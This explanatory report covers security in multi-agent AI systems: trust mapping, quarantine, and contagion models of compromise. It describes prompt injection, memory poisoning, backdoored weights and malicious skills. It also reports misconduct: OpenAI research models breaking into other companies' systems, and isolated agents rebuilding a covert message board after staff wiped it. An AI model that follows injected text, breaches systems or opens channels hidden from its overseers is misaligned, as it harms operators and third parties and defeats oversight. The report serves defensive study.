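# Mapping trust between AI agents, quarantining a compromised agent and testing its state

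## AI agents that trust one another, and how one becomes compromised

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a task, a set of tools and usually some memory. At each turn, the model either calls a tool, such as a web search or a payment service, and reads the result, or writes a final answer. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a job and send one another messages. Much of the information each agent uses comes from the others, so an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or that has deviated from its task on its own, can misdirect the rest. Defences include mapping which agents can influence which, isolating a suspect agent and the work it has influenced, and testing whether an agent is still in the state its operator intended and whether it would cooperate with another agent that is misbehaving.

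Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) is a roadmap from a workshop convened by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It loosely defines an agent as a compound system that contains one or more language models and typically has some autonomy, memory and tools. This loose definition is useful in practice because, under it, an agent's security depends on every part and on the connections between them, so the language model is only one place to look when something goes wrong.

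Suppose a company buys its supplies through four agents. Reader reads suppliers' web pages, Planner turns Reader's findings into a purchase plan, Checker approves or rejects the plan, and Payer spends the money. Messages go from Reader to Planner to Checker to Payer. Reader and Planner also write notes to a shared memory, and Payer reads those notes before it pays. Payer never opens a web page, but web pages have shaped both the plan it receives, which Checker has reviewed, and the notes it reads, which no agent has checked.

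Financial firms already combine agents in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in the risk catalogue of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes customer service, risk, compliance, trading and fraud-detection agents that hand tasks to one another. In one of its scenarios, a compromised fraud-detection agent gives false clearances and a payment agent lets the fraudulent transactions through. The scenarios are not recorded incidents, but the payment agent is in the same position as Payer.

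### Why one agent acts on another's output

A trust link runs from Reader to Planner if Reader's output or authority can change what Planner does. Trust in this sense requires no belief or goodwill, and most multi-agent systems consist largely of such links. Some of this trust comes from division of labour. Planner could verify Reader's price list only by reading the web pages itself, which would make Reader almost redundant. Designers often build in trust as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that systems typically have a lead agent, the orchestrator, whose subagents carry out its instructions without any independent check.

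The language model adds another difficulty, because current models do not reliably keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted text, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) writes an agent's choice of action as y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request and C is everything that has arrived from outside, including the results of earlier tool calls. The model, F, processes both, and nothing in it guarantees that it will take instructions only from q and treat C only as information. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggest that this is because models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage reads, when they should go by where it came from. An agent may therefore follow a peer's message as an order because it reads like one.

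Telling agents to ignore every instruction from outside would stop them from doing their jobs. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks a visitor to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that refuses cannot finish the task. Similarly, Payer has to act on messages from Checker to pay for anything.

In 2025 a group of security researchers measured how much the source of a request affects whether an AI agent complies. They tried to get agents built on eighteen language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to run malicious software. The request came from the user, from a document that the agent looked up, or from another agent. Seventeen models complied when the request came from the user, fifteen when it came from the document and, in the latest version of the results, all eighteen when it came from another agent. The one model that refused the user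 also refused the request in the document, as did two others, but all three complied when another agent asked.

The result should be read with some caution. The 100% is the share of models that gave in at least once in up to eighteen trials (six wordings, at most three runs each), so it gives little indication of how often each one did. The settings also differed in more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to execute what the calling agent sent, and the request reached it as a bare command, without the manipulative wording that accompanied it in the other settings and might have raised suspicion there. Some of the effect may therefore come from the job description and the wording rather than from the sender being an agent. When the researchers gave three of the models a narrow, single-purpose tool, none did harm at a peer's request, but all three did with a more flexible tool.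 The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, several generations behind current ones.

Newer models still defer to the wrong peer. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in sixteen combinations of model and agent software. Each orchestrator could consult four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. In runs where another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky subagent, the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice or let that subagent act 72.0% of the time on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across the systems. Across all 27,826 valid runs, including those without a contradiction, Mao and colleagues tagged 760 (2.7%) with this failure.

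Perhaps more worryingly, the orchestrators relied on labels showing whether each subagent belonged to their own model family. Swapping those labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Consulting more agents helped little. When the orchestrator had to ask all four, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox": agents that trust one another more finish tasks at a higher rate, but they also expose steadily more and drift steadily further beyond their authority. An operator could respond by lowering trust everywhere, but the agents would then finish tasks at a lower rate. Operators therefore need to know which trust links exist and be able to cut particular ones quickly.

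### Four routes to compromise

A compromised agent is one whose behaviour has departed from what its operator intended. The cause can be injected instructions, poisoned memory, altered weights or components, or the agent's own misconduct, so a compromise does not require an attacker.

Injected instructions are commands that someone has placed in material the agent reads. A supplier's page might contain text that tells any AI reading it to recommend a different supplier, and Reader might comply. *What Guides the Agent?* calls such an agent "honest but vulnerable" because it does not intend to violate the user's goals but has mistaken content for instructions. Developers have trained models to give trusted instructions more weight, and have processed outside text in a separate context that cannot alter the agent's core instructions. Both methods help, though the second makes it harder for the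 agent to combine information from several sources. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* judges that the evidence, from studies that used different agents, attacks and criteria for success, supports a claim of partial risk reduction but not of a general solution.

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as it stays in the agent's context, the text that the model sees. Poisoned memory removes that limit. In slightly simplified notation, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that updates itself after each session by Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ), where sₜ is the record of the session, including whatever the tools returned. Before a session with the new request xₜ, the system looks up cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and gives the model the result along with the request. Suppose Reader stores a line from a web page on Monday. On Thursday the system retrieves the line as a memory,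 and its origin may no longer be visible.

Yang and colleagues measured how often this changes behaviour. They planted one bad observation in the first session of each of 93 task sequences, did not interfere again, and watched the later sessions, where the text could act only through memory. The agent carried out the planted aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of sequences, depending on which of five memory systems it used. When they tuned the text to the memory system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%. Four of the five systems kept some form of the bad text nearly every time, but in the untuned runs the agent acted on it in at most about a quarter of the tasks where the memory system retrieved it. Filling the memory with harmless material beforehand sometimes helped. With around fifty sessions of ordinary conversation stored, one system showed no later effect, while another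 still showed it in 45% of runs. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against injected instructions carry over only partly to attacks through memory.

An agent can also be compromised through its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Someone who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger does. Training the model again on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes left it partly or wholly intact, and sometimes rerouted it.

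Components are easier to tamper with than weights, since agents acquire them all the time. A "skill" is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, and public marketplaces offer thousands of them. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. The count includes copies under different names, but it is probably low, because they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Of the confirmed cases, 91% paired malicious code with injected instructions, so the routes overlap. Some skills fetch part of their content from the internet each time they run, so their behavior can change after they pass review.

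Misconduct is when a model, without any tampering by an outsider, pursues its task or some other end by means its operator did not allow. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's research models broke into other companies' systems and took what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Of the ways an agent can become compromised, only tampering with the weights changes the model itself. Injected instructions, poisoned memory and malicious skills leave the weights as the developer shipped them. Misconduct also involves no change since deployment, because whatever inclines the model to misbehave was already there. An operator who compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with the original will therefore detect only later tampering. The comparison will not detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the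 operator took the first fingerprint.

Mistaking one route of compromise for another can lead an operator to apply the wrong fix. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a three-agent system with a shared memory and placed in it documents that read like ordinary company policy but led the agents to disclose data they should have withheld. They then gave 64 of the resulting failures to a published tool for tracing faults in multi-agent systems, which attributed all 64 to the model. An operator who believed that diagnosis would retrain the model but leave the documents in place, and the same disclosures would recur.

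Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that, for any series of logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced the identical series. They conclude that auditing the model cannot tell the two apart, but this goes further than the proof, which covers only logs. An operator can gather other evidence, for instance by giving the same model an empty memory and repeating the task. If the disclosure stops, the memory is the likely cause.

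### From detection to redeployment

Nichols and colleagues treat breaches of agents as inevitable and propose steps for responding to them. The operator detects the problem, isolates the agent, diagnoses what happened, and repairs the damage, for example by cleaning data or retraining the model. Before redeploying the agent, the operator verifies that its integrity, reliability and alignment have been restored. These steps are a research agenda, not a tested procedure, but they show where each of the defences fits.

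Mapping has to come before an incident starts, because during one an operator needs to know at once whom an agent could have reached. If an alarm goes off about Reader, a map of the trust links would show that its notes are also in the shared memory, where Payer will read them. The obvious response, blocking Reader's messages to Planner, would not prevent that.

Quarantine isolates an agent by cutting its messages, permissions or pending actions while someone investigates its state. Nichols and colleagues propose that operators do this in stages. Because isolation comes before diagnosis, the operator acts on a suspect agent, one that a detector has flagged but that nobody has yet shown to be compromised. Some suspects will turn out to be fine, and quarantining Checker over a false alarm stops the company's purchasing just as a justified quarantine would.

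Diagnosis and verification both call for tests of the agent itself. This report uses "immunity test", which is not a standard term in the field, for two kinds of test. A state test compares an agent's whole operating state (its model, instructions, memory, tools and behaviour) with a known-good baseline to see whether it has changed. An exposure test gives the agent bad input from a peer and records whether it goes along with it.

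An agent can pass either test and fail the other. The eighteen models in the 2025 experiment obeyed a bad peer without having been tampered with, so an agent built on one of them could match its baseline and still fail an exposure test. Payer might reject every suspicious message a tester sends and still act on a false bank account number that has been in the shared memory for a month.

Nichols and colleagues are least confident about verification. They point out that nobody can fully prove what a newly released model will do, and that it is even harder to prove that an attacked model has returned to its intended function. By mid-2025 TrojAI, a research programme on finding poisoned models, had spent millions over six years with some success, but its methods required some advance knowledge of the examples involved and did not yet extend to the largest models. Instead of trying to verify a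 suspect agent, the operator can discard it and clone a new one from a validated template. That would work well for Reader, but a newly cloned Payer would start by reading the same shared memory as the old one.

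## Mapping who can instruct, inform and authorise whom

A map of trust links has to separate permission from information. Checker's approval permits Payer to spend money. Reader's notes give Payer no permission, but they can change which account it pays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agents' authority and recommends keeping two graphs, each a set of points joined by arrows. The delegation graph records who holds which permissions and who granted them, back to the human who started the task. The provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division in a running system, where authority passes down a tree of agents while influence crosses between the branches.

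Suppose the company's purchasing manager has permitted Payer to pay suppliers from the bank account, and Reader to open web pages and write to the shared memory. In the delegation graph, no path leads from Reader to the bank account, and the bank would reject any payment order that Reader sent. The provenance graph does contain a path, because a web page feeds Reader, Reader's note feeds Payer, and Payer's order moves the money. An operator with only the delegation graph would wrongly conclude that a compromised Reader could not cost the company any money.

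A sound decision about a payment therefore uses both graphs. When Payer asks to send €1,200 to an account, a checkpoint between Payer and the bank follows the delegation graph to confirm that the manager gave Payer permission to make the payment, and that the permission covers €1,200 and has not expired. It also follows the provenance graph to find where the account number came from. If the number came from the company's own supplier record, the payment goes through. If it came from a note that Reader wrote after visiting a web page, the checkpoint holds the payment, because a web page is not an authorised source for deciding who gets paid.

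In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), a separate model decides which content may determine what. It sees only the user's request and the list of available tools, and from these it writes down which tools the task needs and where each value may come from. Injected text cannot affect these rules, because the model never reads web pages or tool output. The scheme does not protect against false information in a permitted source, so if someone alters a supplier record, a payment based on it still passes. Tracing values to their sources is also hard. *AGATE* (2026), which likewise judges permission and provenance together, reports trouble when agents rewrite a value or legitimately reuse content, because a check that compares text can then lose track of the source.

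The checkpoint should be ordinary software outside the language model. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave open-weight models 450 tasks and changed only whether a statement came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The models' actions differed in 5.4% of "competing" cases and 1.7% of "supporting" cases, which suggests that the source had little effect on them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave models approvals whose digital proof was invalid. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool checked the proof itself and carried out none of these requests.

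A valid proof shows who approved a claim, but the claim may still be false. Zhu and colleagues use the "authority cut" to measure how hard it is to get a false claim approved. It is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise, written κ(x) = min |Q|, where Q ranges over the sets of signers whose joint approval is enough for action x. If Checker alone can approve a payment, the authority cut is one. If the company requires any two of Checker, the manager and an accounts agent, it is two. The measure assumes that honest signers do not approve unsupported claims. Two agents that rely on the same notes may break that assumption, because one false note could mislead both.

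### Building the map

Mapping starts with an inventory of agents, credentials, tools and shared stores. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) points out that an ordinary software inventory may show that an agent uses a browser library but not whether the agent can send external email without approval, keep sensitive memories or hand work to another agent. Surapani and colleagues would also record which data sources can influence each agent, which subagents it can create and who is accountable for it. They warn about "shadow agents", which people set up without registering. When such an agent uses a shared key, the service receiving the request cannot identify which agent sent it.

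For the purchasing system, the inventory is short.

| Agent | Power it holds | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Opening web pages | Suppliers' pages | Findings to Planner, notes to the shared memory |
| Planner | None outside the system | Reader's findings | Plan to Checker, notes to the shared memory |
| Checker | Approving a plan | Planner's plan | Approved plan to Payer |
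| Payer | Spending from the bank account | Approved plan, notes in the shared memory | Payment orders to the bank |

Each entry in the last two columns becomes an arrow from the source of influence to whatever it can change. To find everything Reader can influence, the operator follows the arrows from Reader until they lead to nothing new. Planner and the shared memory are one step away. The second step adds Checker, which reads Planner's plan, and Payer, which reads the memory. The third step adds the bank account.

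The same search shows whether Checker protects Payer. The operator deletes Checker from the map and searches again from Reader. The search still reaches Payer in two steps, through the memory, so Reader can influence Payer without passing Checker. To close that route, the company could have Checker review the notes before Payer sees them, or stop Payer from reading the memory.

Some of the things within an agent's reach matter more than others. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service v a weight w(v) and defines the blast radius of a compromised set of points S as

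BR(S) = Σ w(v), summed over every v reachable from S.

It then multiplies each point's blast radius by the probability that the point is compromised. The paper applies this to credentials, but the same arithmetic works for influence. Suppose the bank account has a weight of 10, the shared memory has a weight of 1 and nothing else counts. Reader's blast radius is 1 if we count only its permissions and 11 if we also count its influence. If Reader has a 5% chance of compromise, because it reads the open web, and Payer has a 1% chance, the expected damage is 0.55 for Reader and 0.10 for Payer. On these invented numbers, the company should worry more about Reader, even though Reader has no direct access to the bank account.

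For larger systems, software can draft the map. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses a program's source code and produces a graph of the dependencies among its agents, tools, prompts, models and memory. The graph includes every dependency the code permits, even some that never occur in practice. For an operator tracing a possible compromise, an extra dependency is usually a smaller problem than a missing one, though it may lead the operator to isolate an agent needlessly.

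### Authority that can only narrow

Operators have more control over the delegation graph than over the provenance graph, because they decide which permissions exist. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that authority may narrow but never widen as one agent hands it to another. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D and the prohibited combinations of actions X. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the recipient gets

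S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The recipient may use only what both scopes permit, and it must obey every prohibition in either. The prohibitions cover actions that are harmless separately but not together, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Software outside the model computes the new scope, so a compromised agent cannot expand its own permissions.

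Muruaga then defines the maximal blast radius of pᵢ, the agent at position i in a chain of delegation:

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}.

Here blast(r) is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator's infrastructure assigns to resource r according to how much damage its misuse could do. The agent has a damage budget, β_max, of which it has already used β_consumed. The maximal blast radius is the set of resources that the agent has permission to use and whose blast values fit within the remaining budget. Suppose Payer has a budget of 0.8 and may use the shared memory, with a value of 0.1, and the bank account, with a value of 0.5. At first, both are in its blast radius. One payment uses 0.5 of the budget, so only the shared memory fits within the remaining 0.3.

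The monotonicity theorem is BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁), which means that an agent's blast radius never includes a resource outside the blast radius of the agent that delegated to it. This follows from the definitions. Narrowing means that the recipient has no resource the delegator lacked. The recipient also has no larger a budget and inherits whatever the chain has already spent, so its remaining budget covers nothing that the delegator's could not. Without this inheritance, an agent that had used up its budget could get a new one by delegating to a subagent.

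The theorem does not guarantee that the blast radius shrinks along the chain, because if every role has the same permissions, the last agent may have the same blast radius as the first. Nor does it prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Muruaga tested the wider system, which adds checks on approvals and on the purpose of the task, against InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents that use tools. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of 510 attempts at direct harm, which needed only a single permitted action. The data-theft result depended on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. An attacker could also split a forbidden combination between two sessions, because the system tracks actions only within a single session.

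For a group of agents, the theorem's more serious limit is that it covers only each agent's own permissions. Reader's maximal blast radius does not include the bank account. But if Reader writes a false account number into the shared memory and Payer uses it, the money goes to the wrong account, even though neither agent's permissions have widened and the theorem still holds.

Small implementation details can also break the narrowing rule. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system in which agents from different organisations prove their identity and delegate tasks. Software checks that the resources in each delegation are a subset of those in the previous one, but an empty list, which means "no restriction", also passes the check. If the manager limits Payer to one account and Payer delegates to a second agent with an empty list, the second agent can then delegate access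 to other accounts. Larsen and Moghaddam disclose this flaw and advise operators who need the limit to hold throughout the chain to restrict every delegation.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) compared narrowed permissions with bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent with a bearer credential could reach all 8,100 actions every time, while narrowed permissions limited it to exactly the subtask it had received, an average of 1.5 actions. The experiment's design largely builds in this contrast, so the result does not predict what a real company would gain, but it does show how far a subagent's reach can exceed its task when an operator passes on a general-purpose credential.

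### Permissions that change while the agents work

A delegation graph from last month may be wrong today. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) keep their graph in a live database that software checks at each request. They start from a common access-control method that derives permissions from relationships. For example, an employee can open a document because she belongs to a team that can view the folder containing it. Ibrahim and Li add agents, their sessions and the delegations between them to the graph of these relationships without rewriting the rules for humans.

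An agent can access a resource only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to and is at the end of a chain of valid delegations from a human who may use the resource. Suppose the manager delegates the bank account to Payer until 6 p.m., and Payer has a session in the purchasing department. Payer's requests succeed until the delegation lapses at 6 p.m., and then fail without anyone having to revoke a credential. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions about the permission rules, every access the system grants to an agent traces back to such a human, chain and session.

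They measured the delay on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 relations. With agents added, the average check took 1.01 to 2.20 times as long. The median check took at most 1.32 times as long and stayed below 7 milliseconds, so a minority of slow checks accounts for much of the rise in the average. Recording a new delegation and session took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, depending on the test. These delays seem small for agents that also wait for a language model, although real organisations may have messier graphs than the simulated ones.

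The database protects a resource only if requests for that resource pass through it, and it limits agents' actions but not their reasoning. In an example with coding assistants, Ibrahim and Li concede that a malicious document may still influence the reasoning of the agent that reads it. That agent's permissions stay the same, so it still cannot change the code, but it can pass a misleading summary to an agent that can.

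Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that permissions should depend on how far the agent can be trusted when it acts. They would allow an action only if T/R ≥ θ, where T is trust in the agent's current information and intentions, R is the risk of the action, and θ is a safety margin. After reading an unknown web page, an agent might keep access to its calendar but lose permission to make payments. To apply the rule, an operator needs a number for trust, which could come from the agent's past behaviour or from other agents' reports.

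### Trust passed from agent to agent

Suppose Planner wants to use another company's price-comparison agent. No delegation connects the two, and Planner has no experience of the other agent's work. In NostrAgent, agents can vouch for one another. An agent publishes a signed statement that another agent has a certain capability, with a confidence w between 0 and 1. To judge a stranger, software follows chains of such statements from agents that the operator already trusts, and combines them as

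trust(A, B) = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − d^|p| · ∏ᵢ wᵢ).

The outer product runs over all the paths p from A to B. For each path, |p| is the number of steps and the wᵢ are the confidences along it. The discount d, 0.5 by default, reduces a path's value with every step. The software ignores paths longer than four steps and those with a value below 0.01.

Suppose one path to the price-comparison agent is a direct link with a confidence of 0.8, and another has two steps, each with a confidence of 0.9. The direct link scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the two-step path scores 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20. Their combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.52. The longer path adds only 0.12, although each of its steps has a higher confidence than the direct link.

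The formula treats every path as independent evidence, which often exaggerates trust. Suppose two agents that Planner's operator trusts both vouch for a broker, and the broker vouches for the stranger, all with a confidence of 1. The formula combines two paths worth 0.25 each to give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, although both paths depend on the same statement by the broker. If each step has a 0.5 chance of being sound, counting the broker's statement only once gives 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.38. The difference is 1/16, which Larsen and Moghaddam give as the largest possible error for a pair of two-step paths that share a step.

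That bound applies to only one pair of paths, and the error can be larger when there are more. If ten trusted agents vouch for the same broker, the formula gives 0.94, while counting the broker's statement once gives just under 0.50. Larsen and Moghaddam have not measured how large the error is in realistic networks.

Attackers can also create fake identities to vouch for a fraud. NostrAgent charges 1,000 satoshis, a very small amount of bitcoin, for each identity, so an attacker has to pay for every one. In a test, five fake identities costing 5,000 satoshis in total raised a fabricated score to 0.48, almost as high as the 0.52 in the example above. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore claim only that the fee deters such attacks, not that it prevents them.

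Even an accurate score would be of limited use against a compromised agent, because it measures whether other agents think the stranger is capable. An agent can be good at comparing prices while following an attacker's instructions. NostrAgent also allows only positive statements, to prevent agents from attacking each other with bad reviews. An agent that sees a peer misbehave can withdraw or weaken an endorsement it already gave, but it can't warn the others if it never gave one.

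### Links that nobody put on the map

Operators sometimes do not know that two agents are linked. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, looked for links between agents that evaluators treat as separate. The study audited 14 deployments of software that evaluates AI agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. Such software often runs many agents at once, each on its own task. The researchers read the code and settings, and ran five experiments on their own machines to test selected mechanisms.

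In mini-SWE-agent, each run had its own container, a walled-off software environment, but the containers shared a network by default. Wu and colleagues placed three freshly generated markers in one container and read all three exactly from another. When they turned off the second container's network, it could no longer read the markers. Harbor, another evaluation system, gives each run a separate network, and the same attempt failed there. When SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, scored two attempts at the same task, the attempts could share a workspace, and one could overwrite the other's results. WebArena, a test for agents that use websites, has shared accounts in which one agent might leave text for another. Wu and colleagues found this possibility by reading the code and did not confirm it by experiment.

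The experiments show that information could travel between runs, but not that an agent would discover how to send it, because they involved no language models and the researchers supplied the other container's address. Wu and colleagues distinguish potential links from those formed when one agent takes in what another has left. Still, a single network setting determined whether two supposedly separate containers could communicate, so an operator needs to map the system as it is installed rather than rely on its design.

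Agents readily use such links once they notice them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on their own tasks with access to a store that nobody had told them was shared. Agents that saw another agent's entry in a listing went on to read another agent's work in 213 of 215 runs in one version of the experiment and 280 of 286 in the other. Whether information passed between agents depended mainly on whether one wrote anything down and the other looked at the store afterwards. The study does not show that the agents intended to coordinate, but an operator has to map the link either way.

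A July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved a much larger undeclared channel. Zhan and colleagues recount that agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another used legitimate credentials to turn a shared repository of software packages into a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A delegation graph would have shown only that each agent had permission to use the repository. To catch this kind of channel in advance, an operator would have to draw a link wherever one agent can write to a store that another can read, whatever the store is for.

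Other links appear only after deployment. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. A tool provider can also change the tool's description, which the agent reads when deciding what to do. Neither change requires new code on the operator's side, so a map drawn from the code would miss both. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewing approval whenever an agent's tools change.

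A map of every link would still not show how a message will affect the agent that receives it. Zhu and colleagues varied the route by which a claim reached the agent that had to act on it. When they kept the final wording fixed, none of 27 comparisons between routes met their threshold for a large effect, a difference of at least 10 percentage points that chance was unlikely to explain. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results depended on the model. In one setting, switching from one route to another reduced actions on false claims by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points with Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference with Nemotron and increased them by 6.7 points with Llama. In the purchasing system, the arrow from Reader to Planner looks the same whether Planner corrects a false price, copies it or turns it into a firm recommendation to buy.

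## How a compromise spreads between agents

A compromise spreads when agents that act on a bad message also pass it on. If Planner copies a false price into its plan, Checker is exposed next, but if Planner corrects the price, the error spreads no further. Wu and colleagues describe this process with a model from the study of infectious disease.

In their model, an agent working on a task is in one of four states. A susceptible agent has no bad material in its context. An exposed agent has received bad material but has not yet acted on it. An infected agent acts on the material or sends it to others. A recovered agent has corrected itself, or someone has isolated or reset it. These changes happen in the agent's context and leave its language model's weights unchanged. Recovery therefore brings no immunity, and the same message could compromise a reset agent again.

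The process starts when an agent deviates without a bad example to follow. If the probability of this is p at each decision, the probability of at least one deviation in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and each agent makes 100 decisions. A single agent then has a 1% chance of deviating, and a group of 100 agents has a 63% chance that at least one will. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but agents that share a model and a prompt tend to fail together. An operator with many agents should still expect a first deviation eventually, and whether it spreads depends on the other agents.

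Researchers showed well before the current models that harmful content can pass from agent to agent. As Wu and colleagues recount, *Agent Smith* (2024) placed a manipulated image in one simulated agent's memory and found that its effect spread as agents interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed a similar spread with text that copied itself from one agent to the next.

### When the spread dies out

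A simpler version of the model needs only two rates. The transmission rate, β, is the rate at which a compromised agent compromises each agent it has a link to. It depends on how often the compromised agent sends messages and how often the other agent follows them. The recovery rate, δ, is the rate at which compromised agents correct themselves or are isolated, so an agent stays compromised for 1/δ on average. If β is 0.2 per hour and δ is 1 per hour, an agent stays compromised for an hour on average, and the ratio β/δ is 0.2.

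The contact graph shows which agents can influence which. We can write it as a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j can influence agent i and 0 if it can't. If xᵢ is the probability that agent i is compromised, then

dxᵢ/dt = β(1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ − δxᵢ.

The first term is the rate at which agent i's neighbours compromise it, which they can do only if it is not compromised already. The second term is recovery. At the start of an outbreak nearly every agent is sound, so 1 − xᵢ is close to 1, and the equations for all the agents together become dx/dt = (βA − δI)x, where I is the identity matrix. The fastest-growing solution changes at the rate βλ₁ − δ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The spread therefore dies out when

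β/δ < 1/λ₁.

If all links in a graph run both ways, λ₁ lies between the average and the maximum number of links per agent, so when every agent has the same number of links, λ₁ is that number.

Wu and colleagues give a more general condition that allows for different types of agent. They define a matrix K whose entries are the average number of agents of one type that a compromised agent of another type compromises before it recovers. The spread dies out if the largest eigenvalue of K, which they call R₀ as in epidemiology, is below 1. If all agents have the same rates, K is (β/δ)A, and this is the condition above.

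This example compares three ways of linking 100 agents with a ratio of 0.2. In the first, every agent is linked to every other. In the second, a star, one central agent is linked to the other 99, which have no other links. In the third, a ring, each agent is linked to two neighbours.

| Contact graph | λ₁ | Threshold, 1/λ₁ | R₀ at a ratio of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linked | 99 | 0.01 | 19.8 |
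| Star | 9.95 | 0.10 | 1.99 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

Only the ring stops the spread. Wu and colleagues' formula for the expected size of an outbreak below the threshold gives 1/(1 − 0.4) for the ring, or about 1.7 agents including the first.

The threshold is a cautious approximation because the equation treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent. A compromised agent's neighbours often include the one that compromised it, so it has fewer sound agents left to affect than the equation implies. Below the threshold, the spread dies out if the two rates are right. Above it, an outbreak can still end by chance, especially while only one or two agents are compromised.

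### How fast to isolate, and which links to cut

The threshold determines how quickly an operator must isolate compromised agents. At a transmission rate of 0.2 per hour, isolation must take less than about 3 minutes on average in the fully linked group, about 30 minutes in the star, and two and a half hours in the ring. Halving the time to isolation has the same effect as halving the chance that an agent goes along with a bad message, because only the ratio of the transmission rate to the isolation rate matters. An operator of the fully linked group who cannot respond within 3 minutes has to make the agents harder to mislead or give them fewer links.

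To stop the spread at a ratio of 0.2, λ₁ has to fall below 5. The operator of the fully linked group could do this by splitting it into 20 separate teams of five. In the star, isolating the central agent is enough, because the others are connected only through it. If the central agent has to keep working, the operator would need to cut 75 of its 99 links.

Sometimes the link that most needs cutting hardly affects λ₁. Suppose two fully linked teams of 50 have a single link between them. Cutting it lowers λ₁ only from 49.02 to 49, so an outbreak in one team would continue there. But cutting it in time would keep the outbreak from reaching the other team.

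A small system can also suffer serious harm without an epidemic. In the company's purchasing system, influence runs only from Reader towards Payer, so the contact graph has no loops and λ₁ is 0. No compromise can sustain itself, whatever the ratio, but a false account number can still reach Payer. For these four agents, a map of what Reader can reach is more useful than the threshold. The threshold matters more when hundreds of agents can influence one another in both directions.

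Shared stores make quarantine harder, because a bad note stays in the store after its author has gone. Suppose 100 agents read and write one message board. Each compromised agent contaminates a clean board at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and a contaminated board compromises each reader at the same rate. If someone cleans the board at a rate c, the same reasoning as before gives the condition

δc > 100β².

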